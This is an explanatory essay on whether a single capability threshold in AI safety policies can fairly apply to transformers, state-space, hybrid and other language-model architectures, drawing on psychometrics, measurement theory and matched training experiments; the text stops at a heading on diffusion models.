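# Whether one capability threshold can apply to AI models with different architectures

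## What a capability threshold is and what would make it standard

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a duty or restriction begins. This may be more testing, stronger safeguards, tighter security, or a halt to training or release. AI companies started publishing such thresholds in late 2023 for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found them in nine companies' safety policies, and some laws now contain related thresholds.

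The models these thresholds apply to no longer share one design. Most language models still use the transformer, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017, but several strong recent models combine it with other kinds of layer, and a few produce text in an entirely different way. Anyone who wants a single threshold for the whole industry therefore needs to know whether a given result means the same thing for each design.

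### Yardstick, cut-off and consequence

Setting a capability threshold means choosing a measure, a cut-off on that measure, and what the developer must do once a model passes the cut-off.

The measures used to set thresholds differ in how closely they relate to actual harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the least closely related. They would use it as a first filter because it is easy to measure and forecast. They consider capability a better proxy and would make it the main trigger for safeguards. They think estimates of risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would be ideal but are too unreliable to decide by, so they would mostly use them to help set the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a practical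 objection to compute in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which is that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text, is another candidate.

Cut-offs are harder to justify than yardsticks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes human expert performance as a common choice. If a novice using the model stays well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the developer concludes that an important obstacle to causing harm remains. That reasoning assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which is a judgement about the world rather than a property of any test.

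OpenAI's policy is a clear example of how capability thresholds trigger safety requirements. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, a system that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before external deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, which must stop until the company has specified adequate controls. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the capability threshold from the later decision on whether a model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to deploy. The case for one standard concerns the threshold, since the deployment decision can properly differ between two equally capable models.

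### Three questions inside the word "standardized"

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a minimum condition, that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it, and leaves companies free to be stricter. Current practice falls short of both. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same ability can cross one threshold and not the other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that company thresholds also often leave unclear whether they refer to the model alone or to the model used by a novice or an expert.

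Agreement among evaluators would still not be enough. They could all run the same test, obtain the same number and be wrong together about what the number means for an unfamiliar kind of model. Three separate questions are involved:

- Does the test measure the same ability in every model?
- Do the scores lie on one scale, so that a given score stands for the same amount of that ability?
- Does one cut-off mark the same risk for every model?

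Psychologists who study animals have long had to consider whether a test measures the same ability in different animals. An animal may solve a puzzle with an ability other than the one being tested, and researchers take care to rule this out. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applies this method to artificial agents and attributes an agent's score to its learning algorithm and training curriculum together. Likewise, a multiple-choice biology exam may measure knowledge of biology in one language model and, in part, practice with multiple-choice questions in another.

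Even a test of the right ability can favour one kind of model, largely because of the test set-up (the instructions, tools, memory, software and computing resources around the model) and elicitation (the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match the effort a realistic adversary would make. It also recommends testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, because attackers can often get around refusals, and separating bad prompting from real limits. Developers should also leave a margin, since people may find better techniques months after release. This advice doesn't specify an amount of effort. A team with years of experience in prompting one design will probably get more out of it than out of a new one, and the resulting difference in scores will look like a difference in ability.

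On risk, Anterola and colleagues supply a formula. For each route by which an attacker might cause harm,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and scale the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards. Two models with identical scores can thus carry different risks for reasons unrelated to their construction. Construction might still enter through cost, because a model that is cheaper to run permits more attempts.

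Architecture can also affect P. For an attack in which several stages must all succeed, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the individual stages. Take two invented models and a four-stage attack. One model succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, so it completes the attack 24% of the time. The other has success rates of 100%, 100%, 70% and 10%. Its average is also 70%, but it completes the attack only 7% of the time. Uneven rates have the opposite effect when an attacker needs just one of two ways in. Rates of 70% and 70% give a 91% chance of entry, while rates of 100% and 40% make entry certain. Models with the same average score can therefore pose different risks, depending on their capability profiles, or patterns of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. If architecture shapes that profile, it affects where the threshold should be set.

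### The designs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *Priming* (2026) describes each layer as having one part that mixes information across positions in the text and a second, "feed-forward" part that processes the result. Architecture here means the design of the network, and architectures differ mostly in these two parts.

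In a dense transformer, the mixing part is attention. The model keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. This gives it direct access to anything earlier in the text, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. "Dense" means that the model uses all of its parameters, the numbers set during training, to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient designs, explains that this design appeals to developers because it lets them make a model much larger without a proportional rise in computation.

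State-space models and the related linear recurrent networks replace attention's growing record with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at a length of about 32,000 tokens, one standard attention layer holds 512 mebibytes of data, a leaner variant holds 128, and one of the paper's recurrent layers holds about 1. The model loses detail because it has to compress earlier tokens into the summary, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) notes. Such models do worse than attention at exact copying and at finding one item in a long text.

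Hybrid models use both attention and recurrent layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) lists three arrangements: Jamba alternates the two, Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel. In the hybrids that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines, the two kinds of layer work together to retrieve an item, with the recurrent layers constructing the query that the attention layers use.

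Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and fill in many positions at once over repeated passes, rather than generating one token after another. Sun and colleagues class them as an emerging area.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a training method, though it often appears in the same lists as architectures. The developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and rewards it for good answers, which changes its parameters but not its architecture. Developers can apply it to any of the designs above. The term "reasoning model" usually means a model trained this way.

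### Architecture and model family

Most comparisons between models are between different families. A family is the set of models from one developer or lineage, and its members tend to resemble each other. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of how well language models interpret recordings of the brain's electrical activity, found that patterns of performance across tasks are more similar within families than between them, although the same tasks still tend to be hard for models from different families. Architecture is not necessarily the cause of the differences between families, because members of a family also share training data and training methods, which can produce a large gap by themselves.

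*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much training on material resembling a test can affect comparisons between models. The researchers compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, according to whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on material resembling the tests, the lead shrank to half a point on each, too small to distinguish from chance. They also produced a similar gap by giving the extra training only to copies of the older models, and removed it by training all the models further. Some model families that had looked clearly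 superior lost their advantage after the same adjustment.

A second experiment holds the architecture constant. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions of it that various groups had trained further for reasoning. The further-trained versions led by 27 points on average in reported scores. The gap almost vanished after a short round of reinforcement learning on the test questions, with the answer to only one example supplied. Only a version trained on the output of a stronger model kept a consistent lead. The two experiments show that a gap of 20 points or more between two families is not evidence that architecture has an effect, though they don't rule out an effect.

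To separate the effects of architecture and training, a study has to change one and hold the other fixed. The most direct way is to train two models on the same data with the same recipe and change only the layers. The Allen Institute for AI came close to this at a substantial scale with Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three quarters of the attention layers of an earlier model, Olmo 3, with recurrent ones. The match is imperfect because the hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, and Merrill and colleagues also changed some later training settings. They ran fully controlled comparisons only at smaller sizes. Other pairs described as matched differ more. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave little weight to a pair from NVIDIA because its members also differ in normalization, position encoding and activation functions.

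Researchers can also intervene inside a single model. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers gave a hybrid model a passage, erased either the attention record or the recurrent summary, and then asked the question. Because the data and training are identical, any difference comes from the erased component, but the experiment doesn't show how a model built without that component would have scored. Public leaderboards control for nothing, so a pattern in them is a finding about model families until other evidence ties it to architecture.

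### The case against one line, and the case for it

The objection to a single threshold is that models with different architectures can reach the same score by different means. Li and Merrill found that, of the two models they compared, the hybrid predicts text better on average, while the transformer is better at predicting the closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one. Suppose two models tie on a test that mixes exact retrieval with tracking changing facts, but the dangerous task needs mostly retrieval. A threshold on the total score will treat the two models alike even when only one of them is dangerous.

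Defenders of a single threshold answer that risk depends on what a system can do. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, takes this view of intelligence in general, holding that concrete capabilities matter for safety and the way a system achieves them does not. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) likewise lists focusing on capabilities rather than mechanisms among its principles for classifying AI systems. A working cyberattack does the same damage whatever architecture produced it. If a difference in mechanism called for a separate threshold, two transformers with different training might need separate thresholds as well.

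This argument is hard to dispute as a claim about ability. But regulators and developers have only test scores to judge by, so it supports a single threshold only if those scores predict dangerous behaviour about equally well for every architecture.

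## What measurement theory says about one line for unlike systems

Psychometrics, the study of how to infer abilities and traits from answers to questions, has a precise definition of the condition a single threshold must meet. Psychologists developed it to check whether one test is fair to different groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. The mathematics applies to AI models with little change.

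### The chance of a correct answer

An item response model is a formula for the chance that a particular test-taker gets a particular question right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, a is the question's discrimination (how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers), and exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. If a = 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance.

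A plain average ignores b and a. Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that such an average treats all questions as interchangeable, which they almost never are. The formula also reveals bad questions, including those that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same a. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about local cultures, uses the Rasch model to compare abilities across benchmarks of different difficulty.

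Nothing in the formula depends on what kind of system is answering. To allow for model families, add a term d that is zero for a reference family:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b + d)))

On a question with a = 1, a model in the reference family with θ = b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model of the same ability in a family with d = 0.5 has a 62% chance. The shift matters much less on easy questions. When the model's ability is three units above the difficulty, the shift raises the chance only from 95% to 97%. A family advantage therefore distorts scores most on questions close to the model's level, which are the questions that determine whether it crosses a line.

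The formula contains only the sum of θ and d, so if d is the same for every question, no number of answers can show whether a model family is more able or the test favours it. Testers need evidence from outside the test to tell which is true, such as a set of questions they have good reason to think fair, or results on the real task. *The Masked Advantage* faces the same problem with languages. It assumes that a translated question is equally difficult in every language, and so counts any gap in the answers as a difference in ability. Testers could assume the same about architectures, but they would then be assuming that the test treats architectures alike, not showing it.

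### When equal ability gives unequal scores

The general condition is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the ability, g for the group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The formula means that once a model's ability is known, knowing its group doesn't help predict its answers. Models of equal ability then have the same expected score, whatever their family. In the item response model, this means d is zero and each question has the same a and b for every group.

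When the condition fails, the effect on a cut-off depends on how it fails. Sühr and colleagues use a linear version of the relationship, in which a score equals α + λξ plus random noise, where ξ is ability. If only α differs between two families, one scores higher than the other by a fixed amount at the same ability. That family then reaches the cut-off at too low an ability and the other at too high an ability, but a regulator who knew the size of the gap could subtract it. A difference in λ is worse because the gap then changes with ability, so a correction worked out on today's models would be wrong for the stronger ones that the threshold is meant to catch.

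Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can assume invariance even among language models, because developers train them to different degrees on different material. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that improves by 10 percentage points in law and drops by 50 in chemistry gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 152. Its overall score rises, but it would be odd to conclude that its general ability had risen too.

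Invariance can also fail on individual questions. *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures* defines differential item functioning (DIF) as a difference between two groups' scores on a question after controlling for ability. Researchers have begun to look for DIF between AI model families, as in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026).

DIF on individual questions may barely affect a threshold, because the effects can cancel. Suppose a test consists of questions with a = 1 and b = 0, but for one family half of them are 0.5 easier and half are 0.5 harder. A model from that family with θ = 0 still has an expected score of 50%, and one with θ = 1 has an expected score of 72% instead of 73%. In medicine, *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* found DIF between men and women in three questions of a depression questionnaire. Yet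 the cut-off for mild depression corresponded to an underlying severity of 0.54 for women and 0.60 for men, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. In *Are there subgroup differences in the accuracy of 'screening' questions*, correcting for DIF in screening for mood and anxiety disorders changed the share of people classified correctly by between 0.1 and 9.1 percentage points, with the largest change for people with a substance use disorder.

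A finding of DIF is therefore a reason to calculate its effect at the cut-off rather than abandon the cut-off. The medical results are only weak reassurance about AI, because the groups there are all human patients, who have far more in common than a transformer and a diffusion model do. Cancellation also depends on the particular set of questions. If testers replace half of them after a leak, the DIF may no longer cancel out, and the same passing score will then mark a different ability for one family than for another.

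### Averages and peaks

So far there has been only one ability to measure. With several, a threshold needs a rule for combining them. Consider two invented models scored out of 10:

| | Biology | Cyber | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Neither model reaches a threshold of 7 on the average score, but both reach it if a 7 in any one domain is enough, A in biology and B in cyber. Any formula that treats the three domains alike, however sophisticated, will give A and B the same result.

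Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) write in *Step 6*, a European Commission training course on composite indicators, that an arithmetic mean assumes perfect substitutability, meaning that a point gained in one component can always make up for a point lost in another. That assumption is reasonable for a student's overall grade but makes little sense for dangerous abilities, because being poor at cyberattacks doesn't make a model's help with a pathogen less useful.

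Averages also need a common unit. Tofallis warns in *Add or Multiply?* that rescaling different measures before adding them, a routine step, can change the ranking. If the cyber test were rescaled so that the same two performances scored 5 and 7 rather than 4 and 8, A would average 6.3 and B 5.7. A separate line for each domain avoids this, because the cyber line is rescaled along with the cyber scores.

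The drawback of an any-domain rule is false alarms. If a model's true score is 6 in all three domains, and the tests have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model will score 7 or more in a given domain 16% of the time. The chance of this happening in at least one of the three domains is 40%, and with ten domains it would be 82%. The chance that the average of the three scores reaches 7 is only 4%, because the errors partly cancel. The average rule therefore produces fewer false alarms, but it also catches model A, the specialist, only 4% of the time.

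Raising the any-domain line to 8.2 also lowers false alarms to 4%, but it misses A more than half the time. Requiring a model to cross the line at 7 twice in the same domain, on independent tests, works better. False alarms fall to about 7%, and the rule still catches A about 70% of the time. Federiakin notes that language models don't tire, so benchmarks can be long enough to make random error very small. But more testing doesn't shrink a family advantage, because d is the same each time.

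Schools face this choice when they select pupils for gifted programmes. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman compare "and", "or" and "mean" rules by the number and variety of pupils each selects. The "and" rule, which requires a high score on everything, is also useful for AI harms that need several abilities at once. The "or" rule, which requires a high score in any one domain, fits better when there are separate routes to harm, particularly if the first consequence of crossing the line is more testing. False alarms would be much more disruptive if the consequence were an immediate halt.

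The choice of rule matters more when each model leads in some domains, as A and B do, than when one model leads in every domain, in which case both rules put the two in the same order.

### Theorems against a universal measure

Some results in computer science, most famously the "no free lunch" theorems, seem to rule out any common measure for unlike systems. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for five of the eight possible inputs to a yes-or-no task. The other three inputs could have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sets of answers. Each unseen input is "yes" in four of these sets and "no" in the other four, so if all eight sets are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time on unseen inputs, however it works. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves the general case by the same kind of counting. On this view, all architectures are equally capable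 on average, so a threshold on ability across all possible tasks could not distinguish between them.

The argument depends on giving equal weight to every answer key, and most answer keys are random noise. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, examine a version for search algorithms, which look for the best of many options. That version holds for a set of equally likely tasks only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every task made by shuffling which input gets which answer in any of its tasks. A set containing a biology exam, for example, would also have to contain every reshuffling of that exam's answer key. For yes-or-no tasks with eight inputs, their formula gives 511 such sets out of about 10⁷⁷ possible sets.

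Real tasks also have structure that different learners can exploit. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave networks designed for images tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, reshaped to look like pictures. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. Language models favoured simple sequences even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single kind of model can do well in many domains. Their experiments suggest that quite different designs share a preference for simple patterns, but don't measure how much the designs differ on any given task.

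With an agreed set of tasks, one architecture can be truly better than another, but the ranking still depends on the set. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove that dependence by including every environment a computer could simulate. They define an agent's universal intelligence as the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments, with more weight given to environments that a short program can describe.

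The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on a reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of machine can determine an agent's score. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own machine, can score close to the bottom on another. One of their constructions puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first move leads either to full reward forever or to none, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that move.

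Leike and Hutter call some of the machines in their proofs unnatural. A natural machine might give sensible rankings, but attempts to define one had failed when they wrote. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the simplest environments determine almost the whole score. Even a natural machine would therefore produce a measure with little bearing on long, complicated tasks such as planning a cyberattack.

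These proofs rule out a neutral weighting of all possible tasks. A threshold based on twenty named tasks with published weights does not require choosing a reference machine. Whoever sets the threshold could still pick weights that favor one architecture, but others could see the weights and dispute them by pointing to the harm each task represents.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined until someone states the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources allowed. He also proves that very small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn such a claim if they bring in tasks on which the system fails badly. The effect on a threshold for an average score is more limited, because changing 1% of the mix can move the average by at most one percentage point. Such a change can alter the verdict only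 for models already within a point of the threshold.

### What a finite test can establish

Once the tasks are fixed, the evidence from a test is partly independent of architecture. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a summary of a model's results over a stated family of tasks, and asks how many questions are needed to estimate it. For average performance, a random sample of tasks gives the same guarantee of accuracy whatever the model's architecture. Halving the error takes about four times as many questions. Covering several unrelated domains multiplies the number by roughly the number of domains, though fewer questions are needed if the domains overlap. Finding only the worst result among unrelated domains takes no fewer questions than measuring them all. The same reasoning applies to finding the best result, which an any-domain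 threshold requires.

Claims that a model will never do something are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator who wants to count the inputs that produce a particular behaviour, and who can ask the model questions but can't look inside it. Inputs 40 binary digits long have about a trillion possible values. By their theorem, 130 million questions are too few to estimate the count reliably to within 1,000, because a simple program can confine the behaviour to a small range of inputs that the evaluator never tries.

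Evaluators can avoid this problem if they know something about how the system works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether certain digits of an input contain an odd or even number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random inputs will reveal a wrong one. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model. If researchers obtain it for some architectures before others, showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability may require different evidence for each architecture. A threshold on average performance over an agreed set of tasks avoids this difficulty.

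### Capability has no natural unit

Even if people agreed on the tasks, the scores would still lack a proper unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares scores with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is as large an improvement as going from 80% to 90%. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right also isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

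The item response model seems to solve this, and Federiakin argues that its estimates of θ have equal intervals. Lewis counters that the intervals come from the S-shaped curve the analyst assumes, and that other curves can fit AI results just as well. (He makes the same criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.) Without an assumed curve, the results can only rank models. The Rasch model has a more defensible unit, but it is a unit of success at answering test questions, and how that relates to ability in the world is still unknown.

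A threshold needs little more than an ordering of models. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which models are above the cut-off, as long as the models stay in the same order and the cut-off moves with the scale. Lewis himself observes that people mostly use exam results as pass marks and rankings. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, rejects most calculations with benchmark scores but accepts using the scores to check whether a model has reached a milestone.

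The order also has to be reliable only near the line, and testers can design for that. In the item response model, the information a question gives about ability θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the question's difficulty equals the ability. A question three units too easy gives less than a fifth as much information. A threshold test should therefore consist mainly of questions about as difficult as the threshold. The Edinburgh depression questionnaire already works this way, since it is informative only about people with more severe symptoms.

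This answer to Lewis has two weak points. The first is that it assumes a single order, which sometimes doesn't exist. The y-axis essay describes two versions of Google's Gemini 3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on the weight given to the hardest tier. Both models come from one family, so rankings that change with difficulty are not limited to comparisons between architectures.

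The safety margin that developers are supposed to leave below a threshold is another weak point. On a scale without equal intervals, a five-point margin may be a large difference in ability for one architecture and a small one for another. Developers could instead define the margin by a second, easier set of tasks that a model would normally master before the dangerous ones. This doesn't require equal intervals, but every architecture must master the two sets in the same order.

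## Experiments that change only the architecture

Researchers can use matched training runs to test whether different architectures master tasks in the same order. If one architecture is better at nearly every task, a single threshold can still work, because the better model crosses it first, as it should. But if each architecture is better at different tasks, the choice of test determines which model crosses first.

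### Why a fixed-size memory makes copying hard

The gap that researchers understand best is between transformers, which keep a full record of the text, and state-space models, which keep a summary of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, explain it by counting. Suppose a model's memory can be in S different states, and the model has to repeat a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. There are D^L possible strings, and the model can reproduce at most one for each state of its memory, so

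chance of an error ≥ 1 − S / D^L

The memory therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits of information, so a memory of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 such tokens. A transformer only has to find its place in the record. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to do this by looking for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputting whatever came next.

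In practice, state-space models fail long before their memory is full. The researchers trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn the task as Mamba, a leading state-space model. When the models were trained on strings of at most 50 tokens and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually. But Mamba matched the best transformer at a lookup task in which it saw the item to find before the text, because it could then ignore everything else.

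The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a series of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different teams trained the two series, but they used the same collection of text. The smallest Pythia model was better than the largest Mamba at finding one person's number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Yet Mamba is slightly better at predicting text than a Pythia model of the same size.

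### Knowledge that a test format can hide

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter models trained on identical data. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, the transformer scored 46% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, with five worked examples in the prompt. Mamba scored 28% and its successor, Mamba-2, scored 29%.

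The researchers then showed each model the question without the lettered options and took the option whose text the model rated most probable as its answer. The transformer and Mamba both scored 39%, and Mamba-2 scored 38%. The state-space models had the knowledge but had not yet learned to connect an answer to its letter. Only the transformer would have crossed a 40% threshold on the standard test, although the other two models had about as much knowledge.

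Longer training nearly removed this gap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 50.1% on the standard format and Mamba-2 scored 48.7%. But Mamba-2 was still worse at looking up phone numbers. The transformer was almost perfect on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had trained on, while Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several digits in the right places.

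Adding a few attention layers fixed this. Waleffe and colleagues built a 56-layer hybrid with 4 attention layers and 24 Mamba-2 layers. It averaged 55.8% over 12 standard tasks, compared with 54.7% for pure Mamba-2 and 53.2% for the transformer. After further training on longer texts, a version of it found numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. *Jamba* (2024) also reports that hybrids beat both pure designs, in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens and in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens.

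*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that common state-space models have no compensating advantage in principle over transformers in state tracking, which means following a series of changes and reporting the result, such as where five balls end up after many swaps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, neither a transformer nor Mamba with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-ball problem for sequences of every length. In the paper's experiments, both needed more layers as the sequences grew, while a traditional recurrent network needed only one. A small change to the state-space update rule removed the limit.

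Olmo Hybrid, the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter hybrid, uses this kind of more expressive update rule in its recurrent layers. In small synthetic tests, Merrill and colleagues found that a transformer was nearly perfect at recall but failed to track state over long sequences. A purely recurrent model could track state, but its recall fell to 68% on the largest test. The hybrid did both, and was the only one of the three to stay nearly perfect on a task that combined them. These differences in ability are real, but they apply when models answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the position of the balls after each swap needs to work out only one swap at a time.

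### How much of the gap remains

Newer experiments show that the recall gap has survived better recurrent designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports 64 training runs, with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The runs compared transformers with three recurrent designs and tuned the learning rate of each. To measure recall, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences giving people's birth years, spread them through unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for the first person's year. The results for the largest models were:

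| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Transformers | Best recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 standard benchmarks (better transformer) | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Birth year, no other text | over 99% | over 99% |
| Birth year, 500 tokens of other text | over 99% | 98.2% |
| Birth year, 2,000 tokens | over 97% | 68.2% |
| Birth year, 4,000 tokens (better transformer) | 94.6% | 50.2% |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would conclude that the designs perform equally. Even a test meant to measure recall can miss the gap. In one popular test, the model has to find a single odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and at 500 tokens every recurrent model scored above 99%. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the odd sentence standing out, so that a recurrent model can identify it as something to keep, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail.

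Five names and years would fit easily into these models' memories, so Allen-Zhu attributes the failures mainly to what the models learned. Recurrent models have to learn which details to keep before the question appears, and they learn this slowly. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) supports this explanation. It measures how well models predict a rare word that followed the same words at least 512 tokens earlier. With ordinary training, an attention model typically gave the right word 1.7 to 2.3 times the probability that four recurrent designs gave it. After training aimed at recall, all four did better than the attention model had with ordinary training. The same training also improved the attention model, which still gave the right word 1.4 to 1.6 times the probability that the recurrent designs did. Training therefore accounts for part of the gap, and anyone able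 to retrain a recurrent model could close that part.

Differences among transformers can be just as large. Allen-Zhu added "Canon" layers, which mix each token with the three before it, and also changed how the transformer encodes position. The new layers add less than 0.2% to the parameter count. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 40% to 93% on the birth-year test with 4,000 tokens of other text. Both versions are transformers, so a rule with separate thresholds for transformers and recurrent models would still apply the same threshold to both, despite their very different recall.

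Hybrids now show little of this weakness. Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3, the transformer it was built to match, with 49% fewer training tokens. After a second stage of training on selected material, it led on all five of the developers' groups of tasks, though by less than a point in coding (32.9% against 32.1%). On RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts, the transformer led by 95.8% to 92.8% at about 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led by 76.9% to 70.9% when both models were adapted to long texts by the same method.

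The hybrid's advantage in predicting text is small but broad. Li and Merrill found that Olmo Hybrid typically gives the correct next token about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 does when that token is a content word, such as a noun or main verb, and 2% more when it is a function word. The advantage is close to zero on long repeated phrases, which attention can copy. In fully controlled runs of up to about 1 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues also found that hybrids learn more from each token. They project that a 70-billion-parameter transformer would need 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size. This is a long extrapolation, and their uncertainty range for the difference in loss at 10²² operations includes zero.

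Later training changed how the two models compared. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid with most of the recipe they had developed for Olmo 3. After the last stage, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6% vs. 69.1%) but lower on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition (10.2% vs. 20.4%). After an earlier stage that taught both models to reason at length, the AIME gap had been only 2.4 points.

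This could reflect a real difference in capabilities, with the hybrid better at knowledge and worse at extended reasoning, or it could come from using a training recipe designed for a transformer. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the training data would help. They also found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply without two software settings. One probable cause is that small rounding errors build up as the recurrent layers update their summary. An evaluator who didn't know about those settings would have underestimated the hybrid.

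### Diffusion models

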